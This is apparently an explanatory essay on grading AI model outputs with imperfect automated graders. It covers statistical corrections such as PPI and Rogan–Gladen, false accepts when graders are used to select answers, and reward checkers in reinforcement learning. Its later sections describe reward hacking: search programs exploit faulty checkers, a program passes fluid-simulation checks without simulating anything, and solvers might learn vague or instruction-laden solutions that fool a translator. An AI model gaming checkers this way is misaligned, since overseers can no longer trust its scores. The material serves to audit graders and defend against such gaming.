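Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects a score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the grader's rate is from the human rate on the calibration set and adjusts the full score by that amount:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all solutions + (human rate − grader's rate on the calibration set)

Suppose people label a random sample of 200 wrong answers and classify 77 as logical errors, while the grader classifies 82 of the same 200 that way. The grader's rate is 2.5 points too high on this sample, so correcting a reported logical-error rate of 40% gives 37.5%.

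If the grader is poor, this adjustment can add more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by starting from the human rate and giving the grader's verdicts a weight that depends on how informative they are:

corrected rate = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (grader's rate on the ungraded-by-people solutions − grader's rate on the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels, using the best λ is equivalent in large samples to a simpler method, which multiplies the number of solutions that received each verdict by the share of them that people call logical, then adds the results. In the audit example from the previous section, the grader labelled 9,000 solutions logical, of which people confirmed 95%,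 and 1,000 non-logical, of which people called 20% logical. That gives 8,550 + 200 = 8,750 logical errors, or 87.5%, instead of the reported 90%.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever the grader is imperfect and the calibration set comes from the same population as the solutions being scored. The size of the gain depends on the grader. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points, calculated from their variance formulas for 5,000 graded answers, 200 randomly chosen human labels and a true rate of 38%.

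| Method | Sensitivity 0.97, specificity 0.95 | Both 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.7 | ±6.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.4 | ±16.2 |
| PPI | ±3.1 | ±7.7 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 | ±6.2 |

With the good grader, the choice of method hardly matters, and all of them are about twice as precise as the human labels alone. With the poor grader, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are both worse than using the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on human preferences between chatbot responses, where the judges' *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46. PPI++ intervals were 27–30 points wide, compared with 76–96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

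PPI++ also did better than the shared correction in Fiedler's comparisons, using the same number of labels. In mathematics, it estimated that the two models were within a point of each other. In biology, it got the direction right but overstated the difference, estimating +14.9 points with one judge and +13.7 with the other when the true difference was +4.8. Even with a larger calibration set, the intervals there excluded the true difference for both judges.

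### Choosing between the methods

PPI is more precise, but it needs labels from the same kind of solutions as those being scored. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased when the true rate differs between the calibration set and the solutions being scored, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. Rogan–Gladen does not become biased in this case, because it relies only on the error rates.

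GSM-Ranges would cause this problem. In the published labels, logical errors make up about 88% of Llama's wrong answers at level 1 but only 22% at level 6. Suppose those shares are correct and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.95 at every level. At level 1 it would report 86%, so a PPI correction estimated there would add 2 points. At level 6 it would report 25%, and the same correction would raise that to 27%, further from the true 22%, which Rogan–Gladen would recover.

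A builder must therefore either label solutions from every solver and level or assume that the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. Using PPI doesn't remove this choice, because Fiedler proves that PPI with another model's calibration set reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction under that assumption. Separate labels and PPI++ are safer for comparing solvers. Reusing the error rates is more reasonable for a single solver whose mix of errors changes over time, provided a fresh sample of labels confirms that the rates haven't changed.

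*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for when there are few human labels. It estimates the true rate and the grader's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces noise, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups cases by the grader's confidence and treats each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. A translation grader could instead group solutions by how many attempts the code needed before it ran.

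All of these methods still need human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The proof covers any automated yes-or-no verdict, including a translation grader's. A grader that is more accurate than the model can save more labels, though in their experiments this happened only when leading models judged much weaker ones. PPI++ makes 200 labels as useful as about 1,000 with the good grader in the table, but only as useful as about 234 with the poor one.

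A builder may also want to correct the counts for all the grader's labels at once, including "correct answer" and "code didn't run". Lee and colleagues extend Rogan–Gladen to this case by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table that gives, for each true label, how often the grader assigns every possible label. Each true label needs enough calibration examples of its own. In a simulation with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 human labels, one category truly had 250 items, and the correction changed the estimate from 312 to 265. Another truly had 300, and the correction changed the estimate from 322 to 280, reducing the error only from 22 to 20. Merging rare categories first would make the correction more stable.

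## Using the grader to select or train answers

The corrections in the previous section fix an average over many verdicts, but they can't be used to identify which verdicts are wrong. This matters when a builder uses individual verdicts to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model during training.

### Why selection finds the grader's mistakes

Suppose 10% of a solver's solutions to hard problems are correct, and the grader passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones (a false-accept rate of 5%). Out of 1,000 solutions, it passes the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. So 45 of the 145 accepted solutions, or 31%, are wrong.

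This grader works well for measurement. It gives the right verdict on 95.5% of solutions, and the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true pass rate of exactly 10% from the 14.5% it reports. But nearly a third of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

The share of accepted solutions that are wrong depends heavily on how often the solver is right. With the same grader, it is about 5% if half of all solutions are correct, and 83% if only 1% are. The grader is therefore least useful for selecting answers to the hardest problems, where people most want help choosing.

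Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a wrong solution passes the grader. If a solver can't solve a problem and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes.

### PROVE: filtering solutions before a vote

PROVE, the filter that Toh and colleagues published in October 2024, keeps only solutions whose translated program returns their stated answer. A solver writes 16 solutions to a problem, each beginning with a plan. The final answer is the most common one among the solutions that pass the filter, or among all 16 if none pass.

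They tested 13 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters on seven benchmarks of school-level word problems, including GSM8K, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The translator was Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, except on MATH-500, where they used GPT-4o. PROVE sometimes tied with the best ordinary vote but never scored below it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by seven of the models.

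| Solver | GSM8K, best vote | GSM8K, PROVE | MATH-500, best vote | MATH-500, PROVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3 | 59.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.4 | 68.1 | 8.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.1 | 73.0 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5 | 83.2 | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 | 58.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 92.2 | 93.1 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 93.2 | 62.8 | 65.6 |

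The filter passed 97.3% of correct solutions but also 33.9% of wrong ones. Many of the wrong solutions that passed presumably resemble Solution B, which carries out a wrong plan correctly, so a program that translates it faithfully produces the same answer. Toh and colleagues read 50 problems that both PROVE and an ordinary vote had got wrong. Miscalculations made up 20% of the vote's errors but none of PROVE's, which were all missing steps or misunderstandings of the problem.

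Even a filter that accepts this many wrong solutions can make voting more accurate. If 40% of a solver's solutions are correct, filtering at these rates raises the correct share to about 66%, so a correct answer is much more likely to be the most common one.

PROVE also rejected as many as 66% of wrong solutions, which is harder to explain. A faithful translation exposes only slips, and slips were a minority of every solver's errors at the original number sizes in GSM-Ranges. Many of the rejections therefore probably came from repair, where the translator fixes a flawed plan and PROVE discards the solution because the program's output no longer matches the solver's wrong answer. In one published example, a solver counted three zebras instead of four, an error Toh and colleagues class as a misunderstanding, but the program returned the correct number.

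When the translator repairs mistakes in a solution, it makes the diagnosis of errors unreliable, but here it improves the final answers because the translator's own ability contributes to them. Llama 2 7B gained 18 points on GSM8K with a translator that could solve 92% of those problems itself, so a user would have done far better to have the translator solve the problems directly. When Phi-3-mini translated its own solutions, the gain was 0.9 points. This is the better estimate of what the filter adds when no stronger model is available, and it is consistent with the results of the SymPy checker for physics problems, which beat a majority vote by at most three problems.

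### When the verdict is a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, the checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the checker gives high scores to one kind of wrong solution, the model produces more of it, so the false-accept rate may rise above the rate measured before training.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (June 2026), Ray tested how easily this could happen. Ray wrote three checkers with common programming faults, fed them generated wrong answers, and fixed the faults one at a time. The checkers graded final answers to math problems, tool calls (structured requests a model uses to operate other software) and short programs.

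| Checker | Fault or fix | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Accepts the first number in the response | 83% |
| | Requires a marked final answer | 23% |
| | Rejects contradictory final answers | 23% |
| | Allows only a tiny numerical difference | 0% |
| Tool calls | Checks only that required fields exist | 87% |
| | Checks the tool's name | 75% |
| | Checks the values in the fields | 37% |
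| | Rejects extra fields | 25% |
| | Rejects duplicate fields | 12% |
| | Rejects any text around the call | 0% |
| Code | Accepts printed text as a result | 55% |
| | Checks the value the function returns | 26% |
| | Adds hidden tests | 0% |

Ray then used simple search programs to look for answers that scored well. With the faulty mathematics checker, these programs reached an average reward of about 0.97 out of 1, but the strict version accepted only 15–17% of the same answers. In a separate test, for both mathematics and tool calls, a search of a fixed pool of answers found a wrong answer that passed in all 100 trials, each time within four tries.

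These results show how faults get exploited, but not how common the faults are. Ray planted the faults, generated wrong answers to match them, and trained no language model. The zeros apply only to those generated answers. A checker can also have a low rate because it doesn't work. The widely used tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

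Graders can also contain faults that nobody planted. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, September 2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents revive old software or rebuild engineering programs from a specification. While building and auditing it, the team found 28 defects in their own checkers. Of these, 24 made the checkers reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. The team had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

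The lopsided count doesn't establish that false acceptances are rare, because people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass. One of the two false acceptances led Liu and colleagues to withdraw a claim from an earlier version of the paper. The task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow. After one output was renamed, a 134-line program passed every check without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported zero for an error measure that the checker should have computed itself.

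Two of their remedies also apply to a translation grader. The first is to solve some problems by the prescribed method and check whether the results pass, which revealed four tolerances that the method couldn't meet. The second is to investigate when several solvers agree on an answer that differs from the reference. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor missing from the specification. In another, four candidates agreed but the reference was right, so agreement among solvers doesn't prove that the reference is wrong.

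All these checkers were fixed programs that someone could read, correct and run again. A translation grader creates a new program for every solution, so translation adds another source of error, and the solver's wording influences the translator. If Solution B's phrase "every weekday" leads the translator to fix the plan, and the reward depends on the program reaching the reference answer, training will favour solutions that quote the problem at length and leave the plan vague, though this is a prediction from how the method works rather than a reported result.

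### Random errors do less harm than repeated ones

Training can tolerate many grading errors if they are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted the test results for every attempt in some groups. With 20% of groups inverted, the trained model scored within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached on accurate tests when trained without errors. With 30% inverted, it lost about two points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

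So little is lost because the inverted groups cancel only part of the push from the others. An inverted group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so if a share *p* of groups is inverted, the average push is 1 − 2*p* times its normal strength, before the training procedure limits each update. With 20% of groups inverted, the average push is still in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength.

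Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, even as the scores the judge gave it rose. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in more than error rate, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of mistake lowered the model's scores.

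A translator's repairs are closer to a judge's mistakes than to random inversions because they recur on the same kinds of solution, which the model being trained can learn to produce. Plesner and colleagues note that their random errors don't represent persistent blind spots, so the 20% figure should not be taken as a tolerable rate of repairs.

### Rewarding sound reasoning as well as right answers

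If a reward depends only on the final answer, responses that reach the right answer by luck are rewarded too. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected model responses to 2,500 university-level science and engineering problems, and human annotators found that 17% reached the right answer by a flawed derivation. For example, a solver asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 might use the circumference formula, 2π*r*, and still get the correct answer, 4π.

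Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models with two rewards. One reward required only a correct answer, while the other also required the verifier, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, to judge the reasoning sound. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average covers seven benchmarks.

| Model and test | Right answer only | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, average | 37.1 | 41.7 |
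| 8B, AIME 2024 | 21.0 | 29.6 |
| 14B, average | 43.2 | 47.1 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| 14B, SuperGPQA | 41.3 | 31.6 |

Average scores were higher with the stricter reward, but the 14B model lost almost ten points on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. Changing the reward also made less difference than training itself, since the 8B model had started at 17.1%.

The verifier recognized only 46% of a set of lucky guesses as flawed. This set was unusually hard for it, because Wang and colleagues had kept only solutions on which the same model gave mixed verdicts over eight readings. They also compared five verifiers and found that those with higher scores on their human-labelled benchmark produced better-trained models. Although they compared only five, the result supports auditing a grader before spending money on training.

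GPT-OSS-120B judged the reasoning by reading it, without running code, so this is evidence for rewarding sound reasoning, not for translation. A plain translation grader would pass the circle solution unless it also changed the radius, for example to *r* = 3, where a faithful translation returns 6π instead of the correct 9π.

### A training result that doesn't hold up

*Code Consistency Preference Optimization* (Tan, Mo and Zhang, September 2026) seems to supply the missing evidence. Its method, CCPO, translates reasoning steps into code, runs the code, and trains a model to prefer solutions whose steps pass this check. The reported gains for Llama 3 8B are 17.0 points on competition mathematics and 15.1 on GSM8K.

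Those gains can't count as evidence for the method. All 20 scores for the four CCPO models in the main table are identical, to the first decimal place, to scores that *MathCoder2* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had reported two years earlier for the same four base models. Two further tables also match. Lu and colleagues obtained their scores differently, by continuing the models' initial training on 19.2 billion tokens of mathematical text and code. Tan and colleagues cite *MathCoder2* as work they build on, but present the scores as results of CCPO.

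The description of the method also has problems. In the experiments, Tan and colleagues chose the preferred and rejected solutions with PairRM, a small model trained on human preferences, not by running code. Their example of "computationally consistent" reasoning is an attempt to solve 1⅙*w* = 4⅔, whose answer is *w* = 4. It "multiplies both sides by *w*" to get 1⅙ = *w* × 4⅔, then simplifies the right side to 14*w*. Both steps are wrong, and checking the second with an interpreter would have exposed the error.

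The translation step used text patterns and templates. Tan and colleagues report that it succeeded on 87.3% of the competition problems and 92.1% of the GSM8K problems, but they don't define success or say what happened to the rest. If the system drops the problems it fails to translate, the model gets no training signal from about one in eight competition problems.

The original work by Lu and colleagues is a better example of using translation in training. They had Llama 3.1 70B find calculations in mathematical texts, write down the expected results and translate each calculation into Python. They kept the code only if its output matched the expected result, which reduced 3.1 billion tokens to 2.7 billion. Adding this material to the training data raised Llama 3 8B from 34.7% to 38.4% on competition problems and from 65.8% to 69.9% on GSM8K. It does little harm here if the model corrects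 errors as it translates, because nobody is grading the texts and a corrected calculation is better training material than a wrong one.

### What this use requires

The solver keeps changing during training, so people should label a fresh sample of accepted solutions at regular intervals. If they find 31 wrong in a sample of 100, the true share of wrong solutions is probably between 23% and 41%, which is precise enough to justify stopping. Stopping is also justified if the reward rises but the share of solutions that people label correct does not, as the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge illustrates. These labels must not be used for training.

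The grader also needs adversarial tests before training starts, because a solver under training may find stranger errors than the ordinary mistakes planted to test the translator. The test set should include solutions that quote the problem and assert an answer, solutions that contain instructions to the translator, and solutions that give a bare number where a calculation should be. Ray took cases that the faulty checker passed and the strict one rejected, then varied them. After one round, every new case fooled the faulty checker. A builder can similarly have a language model rewrite rejected solutions until some pass, then have people decide which of those are correct.

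Finally, the builder has to decide in advance what happens to solutions that the translator can't turn into working code. Every simple rule gives the solver something to exploit or avoid:

- If they pass, the solver can earn rewards by writing solutions that nobody can translate.
- If they fail, the solver learns to avoid geometry, proofs and other sound methods that are awkward to code.
- If the builder leaves them out of training, a vague solution escapes the penalty that a clear wrong one would get.

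It is probably safest to send untranslated solutions to a separate grader, such as an LLM judge with the reference answer, and to have people check a sample of its verdicts too. Throughout training, the builder should also record the share of solutions that go untranslated. If that share climbs from 5% to 20% on the same problems, the solver's way of writing has changed, and someone should read the untranslated solutions before training continues.
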